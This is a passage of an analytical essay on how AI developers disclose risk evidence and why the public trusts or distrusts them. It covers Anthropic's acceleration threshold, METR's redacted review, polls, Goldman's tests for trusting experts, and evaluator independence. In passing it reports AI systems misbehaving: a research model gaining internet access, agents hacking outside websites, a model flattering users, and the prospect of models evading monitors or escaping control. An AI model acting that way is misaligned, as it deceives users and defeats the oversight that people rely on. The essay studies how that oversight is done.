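Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the first week of November, it wrote in its S-1, the registration document that describes the business to investors, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended S-1,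 it said it had determined that the threshold had been met. It said it based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy also counts both observed and expected progress. Still, someone who read only the system card would have concluded "no", and someone who read only the filing would have concluded "yes". The decision came five days after METR's findings, but the dates don't show whether the findings influenced it.

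### Questions that no lesson could answer

Experts were badly informed too, so a lack of education does not explain why outsiders were. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz adds that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have argued for a single sudden jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. An outsider could therefore have analysed every public result correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

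Mowshowitz was not surprised. He thinks people should have believed the companies when they said that what they saw internally was alarming, and that those who were surprised made a mistake. He may have been the better forecaster, but extrapolating from a company's hints means guessing what the evidence contains. People who guess differently can't settle their disagreement until someone publishes the evidence.

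These questions had answers, or at least evidence, inside Anthropic that the public lacked:

- How close to 2 was the company's own estimate in August?
- How well did its unreleased models perform, and when did staff begin to use them?
- What evidence suggests that AI caused most of the acceleration?
- Which bottlenecks might slow progress down, and what does Anthropic forecast for its next models?

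METR's work answered the first question and part of the second. People without access still largely cannot answer the others. A course in statistics would not help them, and a citizens' assembly would learn nothing by discussing these questions unless Anthropic or someone else with access gave it evidence.

Teaching does help people understand published figures. For example, Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which sounds incompatible with the pace of AI progress only doubling. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. But Cotra shows how both figures could be true. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding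 better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive (2² to 3²). New ideas also get harder to find, and adjusting for this brings her estimate of the required productivity increase to about 10 times.

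Dialogue is useful here too, because Anthropic chose a doubling as the threshold; it is not a natural boundary. People outside the company might prefer a lower threshold or want a government to set it. They could debate that sensibly without secret data, though they could not have known in August how urgent the debate was.

### Reasons to keep evidence back

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". People who worry about the speed of AI progress should take this argument seriously. If a rival learned which kinds of training had worked, it could follow without spending months on the failures, even without the exact method. An estimate of how quickly algorithms are improving might also persuade a cautious competitor to invest more. Demanding complete openness for the sake of safety could therefore speed up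 the race.

The same redactions protect Anthropic's business. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out the scaling policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Commercial loss is a legitimate concern, since companies would have less reason to pay for expensive research if competitors could read the results for free. But a company would redact much the same passages whether it was trying to slow the race or win it, so the public can't infer the motive from the redactions.

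Publishing some evidence could help an attacker, such as exactly which steps in making a pathogen a model got right, or how to defeat a cyber safeguard still in use. Anthropic did not give this risk as its reason for redacting METR's assessment, and it would be a poor reason to hide failures in general. The report of the missing biological filters shows that a company can admit a serious lapse, and how long it lasted, without publishing details that would help an attacker.

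None of these reasons fully explains the wording in August. "Our best estimate is just under 2, and it may be higher" would have revealed very little to competitors about how to build a model. Anthropic later had the chance to redact METR's discussion of its private estimate, but left the 1.97 in. The figure may have been more sensitive when it was new. A company may also reasonably hesitate to publish a number it thinks is too high, but Anthropic could have published the number with that warning.

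Many AI companies withhold much more. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by researchers at Stanford University, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100 for what they disclosed, down from 58 in 2024. They were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models and with what effects. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers added new questions and new companies in 2025, so the fall in the average does not mean that every company became that much more secretive. A low score also counts both evidence that a company withholds and things it never measured. IBM's result suggests that other companies choose not to disclose much of what is missing, though a company that is not competing to build the most capable model may have less to lose by disclosing.

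### Ways to get more of it out

A company can choose a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing by using tiered access, which lets approved outsiders read more than the public can. METR's work is an example, though its terms of access varied within a few weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The acceleration team saw far more but had to leave out most of the best evidence. The number of redactions is therefore a bad measure of a company's secrecy, because the company has nothing to redact if the evaluator saw nothing sensitive.

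Access can also shrink while the work is going on. Anthropic had agreed to let METR check how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but stopped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic has since proposed to go further in other respects. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic also published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Several evaluators would be better than one, since the public would learn something if two teams read the same secret evidence and disagreed, but Anthropic could still change the terms of their access.

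A company gives up much less by describing its redactions well. California's law already requires developers to describe their redactions as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. METR's table went further by also identifying which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. More importantly, readers can only ask about a gap if they know it is there. Unlike a black bar, a phrase such as "not yet by a factor of 2" looks like a complete answer. A useful rule would require the public version of a report to include any estimate or range that the private version gives for a published threshold, or to say that it has been left out.

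Governments can also compel disclosure. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. A company can't end such an inquiry by withdrawing an invitation. But the agency was looking for unfair or deceptive practices, a narrower question than how fast AI is improving. The documents it obtains also don't automatically become public.

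Congress could ask the broader question. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants it to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and anything else the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, know about the subject. He would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if they were necessary to get a report at all. These two positions conflict a little, because companies might offer less voluntary access if it regularly led to subpoenas. Their staff might also write more guardedly, as Onora O'Neill warned, and a lawyer worried about subpoenas would probably delete a sentence as frank as the one about plausibly exceeding 2, even from a private report.

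That is a reason to use compulsion carefully and to apply it to every frontier developer, so that the one that invited an evaluator in is not the only one to suffer for it. But it does not justify leaving the decision to the companies. Legislators would also need people who could interpret the evidence, since METR's team spent about 27 person-weeks on it and was still uncertain. A congressional committee could have its own technical advisers read the unredacted assessment in private. The advisers could then say publicly whether the evidence that Anthropic removed supports what METR concluded from it, and rivals would gain little from the answer.

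## Whether people can believe a developer's account of its own risks

Readers of a system card can't repeat the developer's tests, so they have to decide whether to believe the results partly by what they know of the company. Similarly, if a congressional committee's advisers read the secret evidence and vouched for a conclusion, everyone else would still have to decide whether to believe the advisers. Critics of the deficit model argue that people generally judge the institution as well as the message (Claim 3), and that they are often right to do so.

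### How far people trust AI companies

In the largest survey on the subject, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the AI company Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. The total includes people who answered "don't know", so the other 85% do not necessarily distrust the companies.

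The question was also more about power than honesty, since someone could believe every word of a risk report and still not want its author to decide what happens next. Other pollsters asked about motives and character. YouGov, polling for CBS News (2026), asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports a progressive research group's poll in battleground congressional districts, which don't represent the whole country. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives Pew's figures on trust. CNBC and Generation Lab asked young Americans about nine technology leaders. Youboox's *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), a repost of a Euronews article, gives that poll's sample size, and TechSpot gives the figure for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

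| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Whom they trust to make decisions about AI | 15% trusted AI companies |
| Pew, February 2026 (The Next Web) | 5,119 US adults | Whether they trust companies, and the government as a regulator | 59% distrusted companies and 67% distrusted government regulation |
| CBS News and YouGov, May 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Why AI companies encourage people to use AI | Large majorities named power for the companies and replacing workers; smaller majorities named scientific advances and easier tasks |
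| Navigator Research, July 2026 | Residents of battleground districts | Their opinion of AI companies | 23% favourable, 65% unfavourable |
| CNBC and Generation Lab, August 2026 (TechSpot) | 1,088 young Americans | Whether they trust each leader to act responsibly | 24% trusted Amodei |

Some of the wording is loaded. Navigator also found that 65% agreed that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products", but the same sentence also accused them of manipulating politics. Respondents who accepted only one of these charges could not say so. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three in four respondents to the CNBC poll distrusted Amodei. Together with the 24% who trusted him, that leaves almost no room for people who had never heard of him, so some respondents were probably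 judging an unfamiliar name.

As Wynne argued, distrust can be an accurate judgement of the speaker, but polls can't show that it is. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026. Both groups were judging the same company, so OpenAI's conduct alone can't explain why the gap grew. Distrust also varies by country, and Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found it concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people in Britain view AI firms negatively, though they think far worse of tobacco and gambling firms.

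### Warnings from the people who build it

In the disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified food, institutions reassured a worried public. In September 2026, by contrast, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI declared in essays, social media posts and speeches to the United Nations that the most advanced American models were dangerous, and that developers should have them independently tested before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, had resigned that month and called for a pause. The companies kept building, while President Trump offered the reassurance, calling talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

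Many people have believed warnings about AI from institutions they distrust. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. For its earlier *Focus Poll · May 2026* (2026), Slingshot Strategies read respondents Elon Musk's statement that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads. The warning resonated with many of them, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk.

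These answers are consistent. People expect a company to praise its product, so praise tells them little, whereas admitting that the product is dangerous seems to go against the company's interests. Such admissions don't always persuade people, though. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a first round of tests in which the researchers cited warnings as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks but failed to make a plausible case. Respondents supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they were worried.

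The argument that developers "wouldn't say it unless it were true" also holds only if the warning harms the developer, and people disagree about whether it does.

### Alarm, advertising or lobbying

The companies present their warnings as sincere. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training its most advanced models.

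Others see the warnings as marketing. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that extinction warnings advertise how powerful the technology is. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called warnings about jobs from Amodei, of its competitor Anthropic, "fear-based marketing" (Axios, *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*, 2026). Five months later he was issuing warnings himself. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) explains how the pitch could work: if AI is dangerous, perhaps only a few companies can build it safely, and investors should fund those few. The same article calls this a scary pitch to consumers and cites a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. The branding columnist Walker thinks AI companies are harming themselves by trying to "out-warn each other". So if the warnings are marketing, they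 are more likely aimed at investors than customers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares.

Experts and former government evaluators who spoke to the Associated Press suspected that companies were trying to shape regulation, because those that sound the alarm first get to propose the safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction also draws attention away from risks that exist today, such as military AI. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among ordinary readers, but they didn't measure what companies and politicians choose to discuss, which is her concern. In *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, the campaign group Public Citizen had accused AI companies of spending heavily on lobbying after years of warning about catastrophe. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who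 advises Trump, dismisses calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

An executive could easily be frightened, notice that frightening talk attracts capital, and prefer rules that suit the company. The motive also doesn't settle whether the danger is real, because an advertisement can be true. Still, some kinds of evidence would help to tell the motives apart:

| Evidence | If the alarm is sincere | If it mainly serves sales or lobbying |
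|---|---|---|
| Cost | The company delays or cancels profitable models | It warns and keeps to its schedule |
| Private messages | Executives tell staff and investors the same thing | They discuss what the warning will do for the share price or to competitors |
| Proposed rules | The rules would restrain the company itself | The company already complies, and smaller competitors can't |
| Persistence | The warnings continue when investors dislike them | They fade once the shares are sold |

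OpenAI's pause is the best public evidence of sincerity, because a pause costs money. But OpenAI later reported that the pause lasted only from 20 September to 1 October and followed an incident in which a research model gained some access to the internet. A company might have stopped for that long just to repair its security. Anthropic has called for regulation for years, so it is unlikely to have invented the alarm to sell shares, though a long-term lobbying strategy could also explain those calls. Altman may have changed his tone because AI agents from leading laboratories had recently hacked into outside websites, or because OpenAI's share sale was approaching.

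A developer can sincerely warn about AI and still build it if it expects less careful competitors to carry on regardless and would rather stay ahead of them. That belief is convenient for a company, so the test is whether the company would stop if the others did. OpenAI told reporters that it had discussed a pause with companies including Anthropic and Google, but a public, binding offer to stop on stated conditions would be much better evidence that it would stop.

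### Goldman's advice to novices

Few readers of a system card will find out what its authors privately think. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what a novice can do when experts disagree about something the novice can't judge directly. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice can use. He was not writing about AI, but each kind can be applied to a system card.

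The first is the experts' arguments. A novice may not understand the premises but can sometimes see that one side answers objections and the other avoids them. Goldman warned that a quick, smooth answer may show only skill in debate. A system card on its own contains no exchange between experts, because the developer writes all of it. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more useful, because a reader can check whether Anthropic's next report addressed METR's objections.

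The second is agreement from other experts. Goldman argues that additional experts add weight only if they reached their view at least partly on their own. If ten researchers repeat a developer's figure because the developer published it, the reader still has only one piece of evidence. Even two careful evaluators will share a mistake if they rely on the same faulty records from the company.

The third is other experts' assessments of the experts, including formal credentials. These help less with AI than with medicine. A doctorate in computer science shows that someone can run an experiment, but no recognised qualification shows that someone can judge whether a model will escape human control, and nobody has a reliable method for judging this that could be taught.

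Evidence of interests and biases, the fourth kind, is the easiest for a novice to use. Anyone can see that a developer gains from a reassuring result. Suppose a company would write "our safeguards held" 95% of the time when they did hold and 80% of the time when they didn't. A reader who initially thought the safeguards were equally likely to have held or failed should be only about 54% confident that they held after reading the sentence (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). Critics need the same scrutiny, since competitors, campaigners and evaluators have interests too. Goldman also worried about biases that a whole field shares, which a novice can't detect by comparing its members. Most people who can evaluate frontier models chose to work on AI, and they may share a tendency to underestimate or overestimate its dangers.

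The fifth kind of evidence is the expert's track record, which Goldman thought might be the best. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculation can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens. ChatGPT's users made a similar check when they found that a model that had done well in OpenAI's tests flattered them. Developers could make such checks easier by including dated forecasts in every system card, such as how often users will get past a particular safeguard in the next six months, and scoring those forecasts in the next card. But a good record on small failures would be limited evidence that a developer is right about catastrophic risks, and people can't wait for a catastrophe before deciding whom to believe.

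Three of the five kinds (credentials, interests and track record) are about the speaker. So it is sensible for someone who can't assess the tests to ask who wrote a risk report before asking what is in it.

### When an adviser admits a conflict of interest

Since interests matter so much, one might expect an open admission to help. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, an experiment with 147 participants. Some had to estimate the value of the coins in a series of jars, which they saw briefly from a distance, and earned more for accuracy. Each got advice from another participant who had examined the jars closely. The researchers compared three arrangements:

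| What the adviser was paid for | What the estimator knew about the adviser's pay | Average advice |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | It rewarded accuracy | $16.48 |
| A high estimate | Nothing about the conflict | $20.16 |
| A high estimate | It rewarded high estimates | $24.16 |

A conflict of interest raised the amount advisers suggested by almost $4, and telling the estimator about the conflict raised it by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors and earned less than estimators who did not know about it, while their advisers earned more. The researchers suggested that some advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and some may have felt freer to mislead a person who had fair warning.

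The experiment is an imperfect guide to how AI companies behave. The advisers were participants in a short game, with no reputation to protect, no law against false statements and no rival who might check their advice. A developer that exaggerates a model's safety could lose customers or face a penalty. A company's financial interest in its own product is also well known, so there is little to disclose. Nobody has shown that developers write less honestly after disclosing that interest.

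The part of the result about estimators applies better to system cards. The estimators knew the direction of the bias in the advice but not its size. A reader of a system card is in the same position, and a sentence such as "we have a commercial interest in this model" would not help them work out how much to discount its claims. They would need a measurement from someone other than the developer.

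### What dialogue can earn

Claim 3 therefore holds for AI. People judge AI companies as well as what they say, and Goldman's argument shows why that is reasonable. None of the polls gave randomly chosen groups the same statement about risk attributed to different names, so they can't show how much the name alone matters.

The usual remedy for distrust is dialogue, and AI companies already do a lot of it. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. The survey of 52,000 Americans also included people who don't use AI. Anthropic headed its figures on trust in AI companies "The trust deficit", which is the diagnosis Wynne criticised. The text is better than the heading, because it states that companies should not set AI's direction alone and links the findings to policies Anthropic supports, including mandatory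 independent tests and a government power to block dangerous models.

Amodei has also partly blamed the companies. In TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*, he describes a "crisis of trust" and says the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised. He says an advertisement about curing cancer would not help, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". That is a fair answer to people who doubt the benefits, but curing cancer would not show that a company is right about whether its next model is under control.

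Dialogue sometimes earns an institution trust that it deserves. The Cumbrian farmers came to respect the ecologists who listened to them, but they could also check whether the ecologists were right by watching their own sheep. ChatGPT users can make a similar check when OpenAI promises to reduce flattery, but not when a developer promises that a model inside the company isn't trying to evade its monitors. A warm and honest conversation about that promise might make people trust the company more without giving them a better reason to trust it.

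The public seems to want more than dialogue. When Anthropic asked what should happen to ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% of respondents put legal liability for harm among their top three answers, 44% chose safety before growth, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. A developer can use dialogue to learn what people want it to prove, but for risks that only the developer can observe, trust is warranted only if somebody else also checks its account.

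### Evaluators who need an invitation

The companies say they agree, and OpenAI representatives have argued that AI laboratories need independent auditors if the government won't regulate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but developers submit them voluntarily. So for now developers mostly decide which outsiders get access, what they see and when their access ends.

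An honest evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports and kept its access, which shows that an invited evaluator can be critical without being shut out. But readers can't tell whether an evaluator has softened other criticism in the hope of being invited back. They also can't compare METR's findings with those at a company that invited no evaluators. Anthropic's redactions showed that even a frank evaluator may not be free to publish its best evidence.

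Letting a developer choose its evaluator can undo much of the benefit of outside evaluation, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a good evaluator approves 95% of sound safeguards and mistakenly approves 20% of unsound ones. A reader who was initially 50% confident that the safeguards were sound should be about 83% confident after a favourable report (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20)). Now suppose the developer asks five such evaluators without telling readers, and publishes only one favourable report. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent, at least one of the five will approve unsound safeguards 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and at least one will almost certainly approve sound ones. The same report should then leave the reader only about 60% confident. A public register that listed every evaluation before it began would let readers see that the other four reports were unpublished.

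Illinois's new audit law solves only part of the problem, because the developer still hires and pays the auditor. An evaluator would be more independent if a regulator assigned it, a levy on all developers funded it, and someone other than the developer ruled on disputed redactions. It should also be free to announce that a company had refused or withdrawn access, so readers would not mistake the evaluator's silence for approval.

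Government control would make evaluators depend on politicians. An agency that answers to a president who calls the danger a hoax may be under pressure to find no risk, and a later president could press it to find more. Two-thirds of Americans already distrust the government to regulate AI. In Anthropic's survey, far more people trusted independent experts, but still fewer than half. Having several evaluators with different sources of money and authority, each running some tests of its own, would therefore be safer than looking for one that everybody trusts.
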